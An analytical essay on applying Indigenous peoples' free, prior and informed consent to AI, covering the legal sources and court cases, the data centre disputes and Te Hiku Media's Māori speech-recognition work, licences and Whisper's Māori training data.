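Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), one of the rights the CARE Principles refer to, has some basis in law, although no court enforces the Principles themselves. It grew out of disputes over mines, dams and evictions, and Indigenous organisations and UN experts now want it to cover AI. It works well for data centres and for systems that a government runs on its own citizens, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot trained on text from all over the internet.

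### Where the right comes from

The main treaty is the International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* (1989), usually known as Convention 169. The organization is a UN agency, and the treaty revised its 1957 convention, which leaned towards assimilating Indigenous Peoples. Under Article 6, governments must consult these peoples, through their representative institutions, about any law or administrative measure that may affect them directly. They must do so in good faith, "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent". A government that tries but fails to get agreement or consent may still go ahead. Article 16 requires consent before a government moves people off their land, but if the government can't get it, it may still move them after a public inquiry or similar procedure. About two dozen countries have ratified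 the convention, most of them in Latin America. Kenya, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have not.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 143 votes to 4 (United Nations, 2007). Article 19 covers laws and administrative measures, and Article 32 covers projects that affect a people's land or resources. Under both, states must consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. Articles 10 and 29 are stricter and prohibit relocating a people, or storing hazardous materials on its land, without its consent. Because the declaration is not a treaty, its force depends mostly on the national laws that adopt it and the courts that apply it.

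Later in 2007, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave consent its strongest legal backing yet in a case concerning the Saramaka of Suriname, a tribal people descended from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the rainforest. Between 1997 and 2004, Suriname had issued at least four logging concessions and several mining concessions on their territory. The government argued that it owned the land and everything beneath it. The court held that the right to property protects land a people owns communally. It allowed states to restrict that right for a legitimate purpose, but only if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and does not endanger the people's survival. Before granting a concession, Suriname would have to consult the Saramaka, give them a reasonable share of the benefits, and have an independent body assess the effects. For large projects with a major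 impact on their territory, it would also need their consent.

People often speak of "FPIC" as if it were a single duty, but these texts contain three.

| Duty | What the state must do | If the people refuse | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| To consult | Ask, listen and consider the answer | It may go ahead | Use of Indigenous land by the military (Declaration, Article 30) |
| To seek consent | Negotiate in good faith, aiming at agreement | It may go ahead, if it really tried | Laws and administrative measures (Convention 169, Article 6; Declaration, Article 19) |
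| To obtain consent | Get agreement before it starts | It may not go ahead | Relocation (Declaration, Article 10); large projects with a major impact (Saramaka) |

### What a proper process involves

The fullest account of the procedure comes from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012). Together with the Saramaka judgment, it implies roughly these steps:

1. The state finds out how the people make decisions, and approaches the institutions that make them.
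2. It does this while the plan is at an early stage, before it signs a contract or grants a concession.
3. An independent body studies the likely effects with the people's participation. The study covers social, spiritual and cultural effects as well as environmental ones.
4. The state explains the findings, including any risks to health.
5. The people discuss the plan among themselves, using their own methods and taking the time they need.
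6. The two sides negotiate, and the state is willing to change the plan.
7. The people agree, agree on conditions, or refuse. If the project goes ahead, the state keeps them informed while it runs.

At every step, "free" rules out threats, bribing leaders, setting up rival leaders, and striking side deals with individual members. "Prior" means before the decision, with enough time for a real debate. "Informed" means that the people know the risks from a source other than the company's promotional material. The state must run the process itself and cannot delegate it to the company that wants the oil. If there is a dispute, the state must prove that it consulted properly.

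### How an oil company looked for consent

Ecuador did almost none of this in Sarayaku, a Kichwa settlement of about 1,200 people in the Amazon, two or three days by river from the nearest city. In July 1996 the state oil company signed a contract with a consortium that included the company CGC to explore 200,000 hectares, much of it Sarayaku land. The next year, a firm hired by CGC wrote the environmental study without the participation of the people of Sarayaku.

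CGC then tried to get consent for a contract that already existed. It sent a medical team, and anyone who wanted treatment had to sign a list, which later served as a letter supposedly asking CGC to continue its work. It paid some residents to win over others. In May 2000 it offered 500 jobs and $60,000 for development, about $50 per inhabitant, roughly what Worldcoin paid for an iris scan. Sarayaku's assembly refused the offer the following month with the company's representative present, though some neighbouring communities signed. In 2001 CGC hired a team of sociologists and anthropologists to handle community relations. Members of Sarayaku said that the team set out to divide them and that it created a "Community of Independents of Sarayaku" to reach an agreement.

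CGC entered the territory in late 2002, protected by soldiers. Residents stopped their normal work and closed the school for months while they camped along their borders, until their food ran out. By the time CGC suspended work in February 2003, it had placed about 1,400 kilograms of explosives for seismic surveys and destroyed at least one site of special spiritual importance. Nearly all the explosives were still there when the court ruled against Ecuador in 2012.

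The refusal eventually worked, since CGC's contract ended in 2010, but the people had to enforce it themselves and endured great hardship doing so. The patient list is the detail most relevant to AI. People gave their names to see a doctor, and someone else used the names for a purpose they had never heard of. Much the same happened with the blood the Havasupai gave.

Companies that consult properly rarely end up before an international court, so Sarayaku is probably worse than average. But evidence from elsewhere is not encouraging either. An anthropologist who had advised the Saramaka wrote in *Development versus human rights* (LSE Latin America and Caribbean blog, 2018) that their court victory meant major projects throughout the Americas would require consent. But Both ENDS's *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting* reported that Suriname itself was neither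 applying FPIC nor carrying out the impact assessments. When the Saramaka's representatives asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights to revoke concessions issued after the judgment, the court replied that it could not because it had not ordered this in the judgment.

### Whether consent amounts to a veto

Governments and companies often worry that FPIC gives a small group the power to block a project of national importance. Canadian courts have recently had to consider this because British Columbia in 2019 and Canada in 2021 passed laws to align their legislation with the UN Declaration.

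The Kebaowek First Nation challenged a plan to bury low-level nuclear waste at the Chalk River laboratories in Ontario. *UNDRIP and the Duty to Consult* (Paulin, 2025) places the laboratories within the Nation's traditional territory. The nuclear regulator had argued that it should follow existing consultation rules, which do not require FPIC, because the Declaration was not yet law. Justice Julie Blackhawk of the Federal Court rejected this argument in February 2025. The Equity, a local newspaper, reported that she ordered new consultations that met the FPIC standard, to finish by 30 September 2026. But Fasken's *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (2025) reports that she also held that FPIC is only a "right to a robust process", not a veto.

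This is hard to reconcile with Article 29, which the judge herself cited. Article 29 is one of the strict provisions, and it requires states to ensure that nobody stores hazardous materials on Indigenous land without consent. If a robust process is enough, such storage can go ahead without consent. The best defence of the ruling is probably that the judge was interpreting Canadian legislation rather than enforcing the Declaration directly. RAVEN's *Kebaowek’s win at the Federal Court is being appealed* reports that the case has gone to a higher court. Persaud's *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* explains that Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, which wants to build the facility, lost a separate appeal in 2026 over threatened species at the site.

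The other case concerns mining claims in British Columbia, which prospectors could register online before the affected First Nation knew of them. The Gitxaała and Ehattesaht First Nations objected. A lower court declined to decide whether the system was consistent with the Declaration, but on 5 December 2025 the province's Court of Appeal ruled in their favour by two votes to one. Young Anderson's *British Columbia Court of Appeal finds UNDRIP Applicable to Law in BC* (2025) explains that the ruling requires judges to use the Declaration to interpret provincial law and the government to make its laws consistent with it. The province now consults First Nations on claims that may affect them, according to the law firm BLG (2026). The province also appealed, and National's *Supreme Court to hear appeal on UNDRIP’s reach in domestic law* reports that the Supreme Court of Canada will hear the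 case.

Supporters of a veto argue that if a government may go ahead after hearing "no", it has only consulted people, and calling that consent is misleading. Opponents reply that nobody else's property rights are absolute. A farmer can lose a field to a railway, and it seems odd that 1,200 people could stop a power line on which millions depend. Articles 19 and 32 also describe consent as the aim of consultation rather than a required result.

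The Saramaka judgment offers a reasonable middle position, in which the duty becomes stricter as the damage to the people increases. Opponents of a veto tend to imagine a project that does the people little harm and helps everyone else a lot, while its supporters imagine something more like a dam that floods the whole valley. A graded duty can treat these cases differently. Its weakness is that the government that wants the project is usually the first to judge how much damage it will do.

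A right to a proper process can also give a First Nation bargaining power, because enforcing it can cause long delays. The Chalk River ruling, for example, reopened the consultation and set a deadline about 19 months away.

### What the UN experts say about data and algorithms

The most official attempt to extend these ideas to AI is *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a small body that advises the Human Rights Council. The final text, which the UN issued that August, states that anyone digitising Indigenous data must respect free, prior and informed consent. It ends with recommendations called Advice No. 18.

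The Advice asks states and private companies to recognise that Indigenous Peoples have sovereignty over data about or from them. It says that whoever holds such data should respect both individual and collective consent, including when generative AI systems use the data. It also says that states should invest in AI that Indigenous people lead, involve them in developing AI more generally, and hold AI producers and users responsible if they violate intellectual property rights. The Advice endorses the CARE Principles.

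One of the study's best examples is India's digitisation of land records, which did not involve AI. The programme did not account for land that Adivasi communities owned collectively, and the study says they were dispossessed as a result. This claim comes from a submission by a campaign group, IT for Change, so it deserves some caution. But it shows how a government can do serious harm with an ordinary database if nobody asks the people in it how they own property.

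The draft that the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples circulated in May 2025 called for "strict regulations" requiring AI systems to recognise and accommodate Indigenous data. The final text leaves this out but adds that states, museums, archives and universities should repatriate Indigenous data they already have. Repatriating data is less straightforward than repatriating a carved mask, because an archive can return a recording and keep a copy.

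None of this is binding. A 2025 draft United Nations resolution only encouraged states to "consider implementing" the advice. The Advice also leaves out most of the practical detail, including when a developer should ask for consent, what the developer should disclose, and what should happen to an existing model if the answer is no.

In July 2026 the Expert Mechanism held a panel on AI in Geneva. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus complained in *EMRIP19* (2026) that others were already scraping Indigenous languages, oral histories and faces without consent. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway argued that FPIC should apply throughout the life of an AI system. The principle is sensible, but what it would require depends heavily on the kind of system.

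### Systems that governments run

FPIC is easiest to apply when a state uses a predictive model on its own population. Convention 169 and the Declaration both cover administrative measures, whether or not land is involved. The duty falls on a government that can be sued, and officials start using the model's scores on a specific date.

Argentina ratified Convention 169 in 2000, so Salta's ministry arguably had to consult Wichí institutions before it sent agents into Wichí homes to record families' circumstances and GPS positions. The argument that a programme for all poor families does not affect an Indigenous people "directly" might work for a tax reform, but it is unconvincing when most people in the area are Wichí.

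Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim to be asked for consent to the national child-welfare model that Eticas audited. The model predicts which children the authorities will separate from their families, and it gave Indigenous children higher risk scores than others. Article 7 of the Declaration condemns forcibly removing a people's children to another group. Protecting a child from abuse is different, and nobody should need a council's permission to rescue an individual child in danger. But a system that steers officials towards Indigenous families affects a people's future at least as much as a medium-sized mine does. Under the graded approach, the government should have to do more than notify the affected peoples.

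### What "prior" can mean for a general-purpose model

A mine has one site and a date when digging starts. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, trains it on text and recordings copied from many places. The developer then adjusts the model and sells access to other companies, which build products the developer may never hear about. A few months later, it may train a new model on much of the same data. By the time a people learns that its stories are in the training data, it seems too late for prior consent.

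The Sarayaku case suggests a way around this. Ecuador ratified Convention 169 in 1998, two years after it signed the oil contract. The court held that the duty to consult still applied to later decisions and later effects of the old project. By the same reasoning, a developer that has already copied a people's stories can still ask before it makes the next decision:

- **Before collecting** the material, which is best, because the people can refuse without having to chase copies.
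- **Before training** a new model. The developer can simply leave the material out, at little cost to itself.
- **Before releasing** the model, especially if customers will be able to download it.
- **Before a new use**, such as selling a voice that imitates the people's storytellers.

Releasing a model for download can't be undone, so it is the step most like flooding a valley. The case for requiring developers to obtain consent, rather than just seek it, is therefore strongest at this step.

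Retraining makes consent harder to define, but also more practical. Suppose a developer wants material from 500 peoples, each consultation takes a year, and the developer has 50 teams. Asking everyone would take ten years. A mining company could hardly wait that long, but the developer can train this year's model without material from the peoples it has not reached, then add material to later models as more peoples agree. The early models will be worse at some languages, which matters to speakers who want to use the models. Storslett herself said that AI could help keep languages accessible where few people have the expertise.

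### What "informed" can mean

Unlike an oil company, which can say where it will drill, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything that customers will do with it, so it cannot obtain fully informed consent in the sense of the Sarayaku judgment. It can still disclose many things, including which recordings it wants, whether the model will be able to speak the language, whether outsiders can download it, and what happens to the data if another company buys the business. It can also test an earlier model and show the people what that model gets wrong about them.

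A people might consent to only some uses, for example allowing translation but not the retelling of sacred stories. A general-purpose model is badly suited to this condition because a model that has learned a language from the stories may also be able to repeat them, and users sometimes get around the filters developers add. A separate tool trained and kept only for translation would meet the condition much better. For a general-purpose model, the people would have to decide whether to allow their material to be used at all, knowing that the developer cannot fully control what happens next. They are capable of making that decision, and many would presumably refuse.

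Which material needs a people's consent is also unclear. Article 31 of the Declaration gives Indigenous Peoples the right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literature, and Article 11 requires states to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without FPIC. A ceremonial song falls within this fairly clearly, but a young woman's blog about football, written in the same language, does not. Because the blog is hers, it would be strange if she needed a council's approval to let a company use it, or if the council could approve that use over her objection. Yet posts like hers may make up much of the web text in a small language, so a developer could train a model on the language without using anything a court would call heritage.

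The duty to seek consent under Convention 169 and the Declaration falls mainly on states, while the developer is usually a company in another country. A people in the Philippines cannot rely on Convention 169 against the United States, which never ratified it. The Philippine government could refuse to buy models whose makers had not sought consent, but that would influence only developers that wanted the contract. Some companies may follow FPIC voluntarily. According to the Expert Mechanism's draft, some large Russian mining companies have adopted policies in line with it, while many smaller firms skip consultation altogether.

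### Consent that people can renew or withdraw

If one agreement at the start cannot cover a model's whole life, consent can expire after a fixed term, which a tribe might require for its eye photographs. It could also lapse whenever the developer trains a new model, changes the purpose or sells the company. Such conditions would be strange for a dam but are less demanding for a model, which its maker will probably replace soon. If the community does not renew its consent, the developer leaves its material out of the next version and retires the old one on an agreed date.

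For a people to be able to withdraw consent, the developer would need to keep a record of which models were trained on which material. The people would need access to that record, because they cannot withdraw from a model they do not know about. Someone independent would also have to check the record, which a developer with trade secrets to protect will not want.

Renewal also burdens the people asked to consent. The Expert Mechanism's draft describes "research fatigue" among Inuit in Greenland, who are tired of constant studies that bring them no noticeable benefit. A council that receives a request from a different developer every month could easily start approving them unread, much as people click "agree" on a website. It would probably do better to publish standing rules that refuse some uses outright and offer standard terms for others, and save its meetings for unusual requests.

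### A data centre in Cree territory

Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, are much closer to what FPIC was designed for. Each one has a site, needs a lot of power, and may be there for decades. Storslett told the Geneva panel that large data centres were already putting pressure on Sápmi, the Sámi homeland in northern Europe, on top of mining and other industries. This matters for any test that depends on the size of the impact, because the damage adds up. A single data centre might look minor, but a reindeer herder who has already lost pasture to a mine may not be able to spare any more.

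A dispute in Alberta, Canada, shows how the standard applies to a very large project. In December 2024 the investor Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley, a complex of AI data centres planned for the Municipal District of Greenview. It would eventually cost about 70 billion Canadian dollars and use 7.5 gigawatts of power, more than half of Alberta's peak electricity demand. In January 2025 Sheldon Sunshine, chief of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, objected in an open letter to Premier Danielle Smith that nobody had consulted the Nation about a project in its traditional territory. He also raised concerns about water and treaty rights.

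By the Inter-American Court's standards, a project of this size would clearly need consent, and the people affected should have heard about it before the public did. But Canada does not accept that court's jurisdiction. Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult when considering a decision that may harm Indigenous or treaty rights. A government can therefore argue that an investor's announcement is not such a decision, and that consultation can wait until someone applies for a permit.

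This argument has some merit, because until construction starts a developer can still move or shrink a data centre, whereas Ecuador had already signed a contract. But once a developer has announced a location, a size and a price, changing them is awkward, and investors and local officials will have begun to count on them. Consultation at that stage tends to be about the conditions for building rather than whether to build at all. It would count as "prior" only if the Nation's answer could still change the site or stop the project.

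The recent rulings would give the Nation only limited help. The Gitxaała decision interprets a British Columbia law that has no equivalent in Alberta. The Kebaowek decision concerns a federal regulator, so it would matter mainly if the project needed a federal permit. Two First Nations on either side of a provincial border can therefore have quite different means of resisting the same kind of building.

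The Nation might also decide it wants the project on better terms. The Saramaka judgment entitles a people to a reasonable share of the benefits, which for a data centre could include computing time as well as money. Storslett said the Sámi AI Lab, at a Sámi university, has built useful tools for its community on very limited funding. A lab like that could do a lot with a tiny fraction of 7.5 gigawatts.

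## Māori speech recognition at Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, built its own software for turning spoken Māori into text rather than accept an outside company's AI or go without. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), who all work for the station, describe how it did this. The station answers to the five tribes of its region.

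The Māori language, te reo Māori, declined rapidly between 1900 and 1950, and only 4.3 per cent of New Zealanders now speak it fluently. Te Hiku has archived its broadcasts since 1990, so it holds recordings of many speakers whom learners would like to imitate. Transcribing them by hand is slow. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, explains that big technology companies saw no economic opportunity in the language, so Te Hiku had to train its own models. (Keoni Mahelona, who is Hawaiian, is its chief technology officer.)

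### Ten days of recording

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with exact transcripts. Te Hiku began by explaining the project to elders and asking them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. This was too slow, according to *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a blog post by NVIDIA, whose chips Te Hiku uses. The station also needed recordings of children, middle-aged people and second-language learners.

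In 2018 Te Hiku Media ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori to collect recordings of speech. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, totalling 310 hours. Each person contributed about seven and a half minutes on average. Everyone read from a script, so nobody had to transcribe the recordings.

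Te Hiku told contributors that they would still own their audio and that it would look after the recordings as kaitiaki, or guardian. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist on the project, said only a Māori organisation could have done it. His claim is hard to test because nobody ran the same campaign under a foreign company's name, but people don't usually give their voices so quickly to an organisation they distrust. According to NVIDIA, Te Hiku collected the recordings under its own licence, which allows it to use them only for the benefit of Māori. Selling them to an outside company might have paid well, but contributors had read phrases for a Māori radio station and had not agreed to supply anyone else.

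Consent is less clear for the archive. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) says that Te Hiku builds its models only from material people contributed with full consent, but an elder the station interviewed in 1992 can hardly have agreed to speech recognition. RNZ, the public broadcaster, describes one way to deal with old recordings. The archive Ngā Taonga consulted iwi (tribes) before any sharing began. The organisations involved then agreed to share only material that had already been broadcast, and to allow no reuse beyond the agreed purposes.

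### From 27 per cent to 10

Engineers usually judge a speech recogniser by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says "we sold the old boat" and the software writes "we sold a boat", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 2 out of 5, or 40 per cent.

Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as it changed both its model design and its training data. Its first recogniser used Mozilla's DeepSpeech, an open-source recurrent neural network, which processes a recording in order and keeps a summary of what came before. Te Hiku later moved to NVIDIA's version of a design called Conformer, which analyses short stretches of sound to help recognise individual consonants and vowels. It also relates distant parts of the recording to each other, so a clear word late in a sentence can help identify an unclear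 one near the start. Te Hiku also increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000, not all of it in Māori.

Leoni and colleagues do not separate the effect of more data from that of the new design, but research on OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, allows a rough estimate. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, compared languages and found that the error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in training data. Te Hiku's data grew about twelvefold, so on that pattern more data alone would have cut the error rate from 27 per cent to about 14. The new design may account for much of the remaining improvement.

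The 10 per cent figure comes from test sentences that Te Hiku chose itself. NVIDIA reports that the system is 92 per cent accurate for Māori but only 82 per cent accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English, which is a weakness in a country where most people who know some Māori also speak English.

### The release that language specialists blocked

When a second person started talking, one version of the model often left out the words until the first speaker spoke again. Te Hiku's data specialists made a 60-minute test from radio news items, each with a presenter and two interview clips. The engineers then trained a new model on extra examples made by joining recordings of different people. The new model had a lower word error rate and was ready by the usual standard.

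The language specialists then read the new model's transcripts. Māori speakers usually pronounce "wh" roughly as "f", but native speakers in Te Taitokerau, the northern region, commonly pronounce it as "h". A northerner says "hakarongo" for *whakarongo* (to listen), though everyone spells it with "wh". Earlier models had spelled such words correctly, but the new one only sometimes did. It turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", two real words that make no sense together. It also confused *ko* and *kua*, which can both begin a sentence.

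The specialists were willing to release a model that confused *ko* and *kua*, because the result was still grammatical and unlikely to upset anyone, but not one that garbled the speech of the tribes it was for.

The average score could not settle this, because it treats every word alike. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 words, 100 are northern "wh" words. The old model makes 1,100 errors, none on the "wh" words. The new model splits half of the "wh" words in two, which counts as 100 errors because each split produces one wrong word and one added word. If it makes 200 fewer errors elsewhere, its total is 1,000, and the error rate falls from 11 to 10 per cent even though half of a northern speaker's "wh" words are now garbled.

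The fault also mattered because Te Hiku wants the system to help restore the way native speakers talk. Software that worked better for the standard accent than for the northern one would give young northerners a reason to drop theirs.

The team suspected the cause was 930 hours of English recordings it had added to improve bilingual transcription. English words such as "happy" pair the sound "h" with the letter "h", so the extra English may have weakened the link between a spoken "h" and a written "wh". The engineers added about 90 hours of regionally varied speech from Kōrero Māori and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switch between the two languages. The fault went away, or at least shrank enough for the specialists to approve the release, and the word error rate fell further. This doesn't prove that the English recordings caused the fault, because the engineers changed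 two things at once and the regional speech would probably have helped whatever the cause was.

Leoni and colleagues are describing their own work, and they do not say how many words the fault affected. The episode still shows what a community gains by controlling a system. Te Hiku's specialists could have the model itself retrained, while Penda's clinicians in Nairobi could get only the instructions to OpenAI's model rewritten. A foreign company could also hire Māori linguists, but it would have to let them delay a release with a better average score because of one region's accent. Few companies seem likely to do that for a language with so few customers.

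### What Whisper's 1,381 hours contain

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web and released it in September 2022, free for anyone to download. Te Hiku objected in a post titled *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Their main questions were where the developers of such models got their Indigenous data, "who gave them access to it", and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result (quoted in Willison, 2023, *8th February 2023*).

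The post also said that OpenAI had trained Whisper on 1,381 hours of Māori, which would be more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its campaign. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* includes that figure, but only in its list of translation data. The paper's list of languages for which OpenAI had recordings with transcripts in the same language does not include Māori.

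The difference comes from how OpenAI sorted its data. One program predicted the language of each recording, and another identified the language of the accompanying text. If the two matched, OpenAI used the pair to train transcription. Otherwise it discarded the pair, unless the text was in English, in which case it used the pair to train translation. The 1,381 hours are therefore recordings that a program labelled as Māori and that came with English text. Any recordings that were actually in Māori trained the model to translate Māori into English, which is of little use to people trying to get more Māori written and spoken.

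Some of it was probably not Māori. Radford and colleagues looked into the suspiciously large amount of Welsh translation data and found that most of it was English speech with English captions, which the program had mistaken for Welsh. They do not report a similar check for Māori, but there are signs of the same problem. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, the best Whisper model scored 10 for Māori and 24 for Tagalog, a distantly related language for which OpenAI had only 894 hours of translation data. (The comparison is not decisive, since Javanese, another relative, scored 6 with 622 hours.)

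More recent evidence points to the same conclusion. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tested several versions of Whisper on an interview in English with some Cantonese and Taishanese. In six of eight configurations, Whisper identified the main language as Māori. A model trained on English recordings labelled as Māori might well make that mistake.

So Te Hiku's figure is probably too high, perhaps by a lot. Its main objection still holds, and in one way the error strengthens it, because a developer that cannot tell which of its recordings are in Māori cannot ask Māori speakers for permission.

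Removing Māori from Whisper proved nearly impossible. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell asked for Whisper to be retrained without the language. Someone replied that only OpenAI had the data and could retrain the model, and suggested instead a setting that stops Whisper from choosing Māori as the language of a transcript. The setting would not remove anything the model had learned, and a Māori speaker using Whisper with this setting would get a worse transcript. Mahelona wrote that Te Hiku was not asking for the data, only to know what data OpenAI had used and how it had obtained it.

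### How well general models handle Māori

Whisper transcribed Māori poorly when it came out. On Fleurs, a public test in which native speakers read translated sentences aloud, the best version had a word error rate of 38.5 per cent. Te Hiku's 10 per cent comes from a different test, but the gap is too large for the choice of test to explain all of it.

According to Best of AI's summary, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Te Hiku reduced Whisper's error rate significantly by training it further on Māori and New Zealand English, but said it would not use such a model in its products for ethical reasons. The model it refused worked at least to some degree, but Māori speakers lost little at the time because Te Hiku had a good recogniser of its own.

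Other people don't need Te Hiku's agreement to do the same. Hugging Face's *Whisper Small Maori* describes a small version of Whisper that somebody trained further on the public Fleurs recordings. Its error rate was 30.5 per cent, about half the 59.5 per cent OpenAI reported for the original small model, and lower than that of OpenAI's largest model.

Chatbots have since become fluent in written Māori. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all answer questions in the standard form taught in schools, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026). Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, concedes in the article that the companies' models work well. He objects that the companies took the material without asking and that Māori do not own what was made from it. Speech may have lagged behind. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told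 Scoop (2024) that the pronunciation of OpenAI's and Google's tools was so bad that no proficient speaker could have been involved. The models have improved greatly in other respects since then.

Te Hiku's case for its own system was partly about quality and partly about control. The quality argument gets weaker with every new general model, though it may last longer for regional accents than for the standard language. The control argument does not depend on how good any model is.

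### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku shares its tools under the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. The licence writes something like the "authority to control" in the CARE Principles into a contract. It has several versions for different products.

Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the service that lets other people's software use the recogniser. Te Hiku may grant access to those whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. Whoever submits a recording remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers Te Hiku's transcription platform, forbids using the platform to build Māori datasets or language models. The Spinoff reports that the licence also rules out discrimination, surveillance and tracking.

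The licence text argues against making everything open because most Māori may lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so open data would mainly help those who already have computing power and engineers. This is a good argument about recordings, though it is in slight tension with Te Hiku's own history, since its first recogniser was built on open software from Mozilla. But Mozilla chose to give that software away, and Te Hiku is asking to decide for itself whether to share its data.

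Te Hiku enforces the licence mostly by keeping the model on its own servers. A program that connects to it, such as NZILBB's *Papa Reo*, needs an access token, and Te Hiku can presumably stop accepting the token of anyone who breaks the rules. This is much more effective than suing. OpenAI cannot cut off access to Whisper in this way because it released the model for anyone to download.

The law offers weaker protection. Someone who accepts the licence and then breaks it may be in breach of contract, but the terms refer to customs that a foreign court may not know, and the licence is, by its own description, a work in progress. It does not bind a company that never accepted it and copies Māori speech from a public website. The University of Waikato's *TKRI IP Guidelines* (2024) notes that gaps remain in the protection of Māori data and that intellectual property law needs reform.

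A government innovation lab has also made the licence the default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* explains that the lab writes the licence into the image, report or video so that the conditions stay with the file when someone copies it.

### Two African alternatives

Te Hiku's licence depends on a guardian who judges each request and has limited time. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) says the team is small and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them. Two African projects rely more on fixed rules.

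Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, users in Africa and other developing countries pay nothing, but must share any modified dataset on the same terms and only within those countries. Users elsewhere also owe the data's owners royalties or some other benefit, as CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* explains. Maseno University in Kenya has used the licence for datasets in Dholuo, the Luo language, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*.

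A developer can tell from these terms what its obligations are, which it cannot do with a licence based on custom. But location is a crude measure of need. A large Nigerian bank would pay nothing, while a Luo student in London would owe something, and an American company might try to qualify by opening an office in Nairobi. The free licence is also irrevocable, so a community that regrets granting it cannot withdraw it.

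*The Esethu Framework* (2025) proposes that companies pay to use a dataset and that the income fund the collection of more data in the same language. Its developers tried the idea with recordings of isiXhosa, a South African language, and found that training on them improved speech recognition by up to 4.6 per cent. This shows that the recordings are useful, but not that enough customers will pay for them. With few customers, reinvestment would be slow to start.

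Under both licences, selling access is acceptable if the terms are fair. Te Hiku's licence first requires that the use would benefit Māori, so a generous offer could still be rejected.

### A voice for one dialect

Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng built a text-to-speech system for a single dialect, Waikato-Maniapoto. In Māori, vowel length can change a word's meaning. *Keke* means cake and *kēkē* means armpit, so a synthetic voice based on English pronunciation can easily say the wrong word.

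The voice belongs to Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher who agreed to be recorded and was paid. Her recordings total 7 hours and 45 minutes, while developers of such systems usually recommend hundreds of hours. Eng first converted the text into symbols for sounds, so the model had less to learn than if it had worked out pronunciation from spelling alone. He adapted the conversion rules from an open-source program.

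IEEE Spectrum reports a word error rate of 6.78 per cent for how accurately the system speaks, which isn't comparable with Te Hiku's 10 per cent for transcription. In the more telling test, 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, had to say which recordings were human. They were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Te Hiku asked for voices from many regions, but Keegan wants each tribe to have its own models. He told Te Ao Māori News that the richness of the language lies in its dialects (*University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI*, 2026). He has not released the voice publicly. He says it belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property law, but that in Māori terms it is a treasure from her ancestors and belongs to the collective, so he is discussing guardianship with her three iwi.

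### Public money, small markets and free products

In 2019 New Zealand's business ministry awarded Te Hiku NZ$13 million for a seven-year project, and the announcement promised tools that would let all New Zealanders use Māori with their devices, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. Taxpayers cannot download the model, but they have a good claim to use the tools on fair terms. Their claim to the recordings is much weaker, because the speakers gave those to Te Hiku and not to the ministry. The state also has a special reason to pay for the language's recovery without taking ownership, because it spent generations trying to replace Māori with English. A more practical worry is that a community that depends on one ministry's grants can lose its system in a budget round once the seven years end.

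Few languages can count on a grant of that size. It came to roughly NZ$60 for each fluent speaker of Māori, but for a language with 2,000 speakers the same sum would be NZ$6,500 each. The Waikato voice shows that some tools are now much cheaper to make, but it too relied on gifts. Google contributed money without conditions, and a Wellington company is providing hosting and computing power for one year. Keegan's longer-term plan to build a separate large language model for each tribe would cost far more and need much more text than most dialects have. For the smallest languages, adapting somebody else's general model may be the only realistic option, and the community's influence would then depend on the terms it could get.

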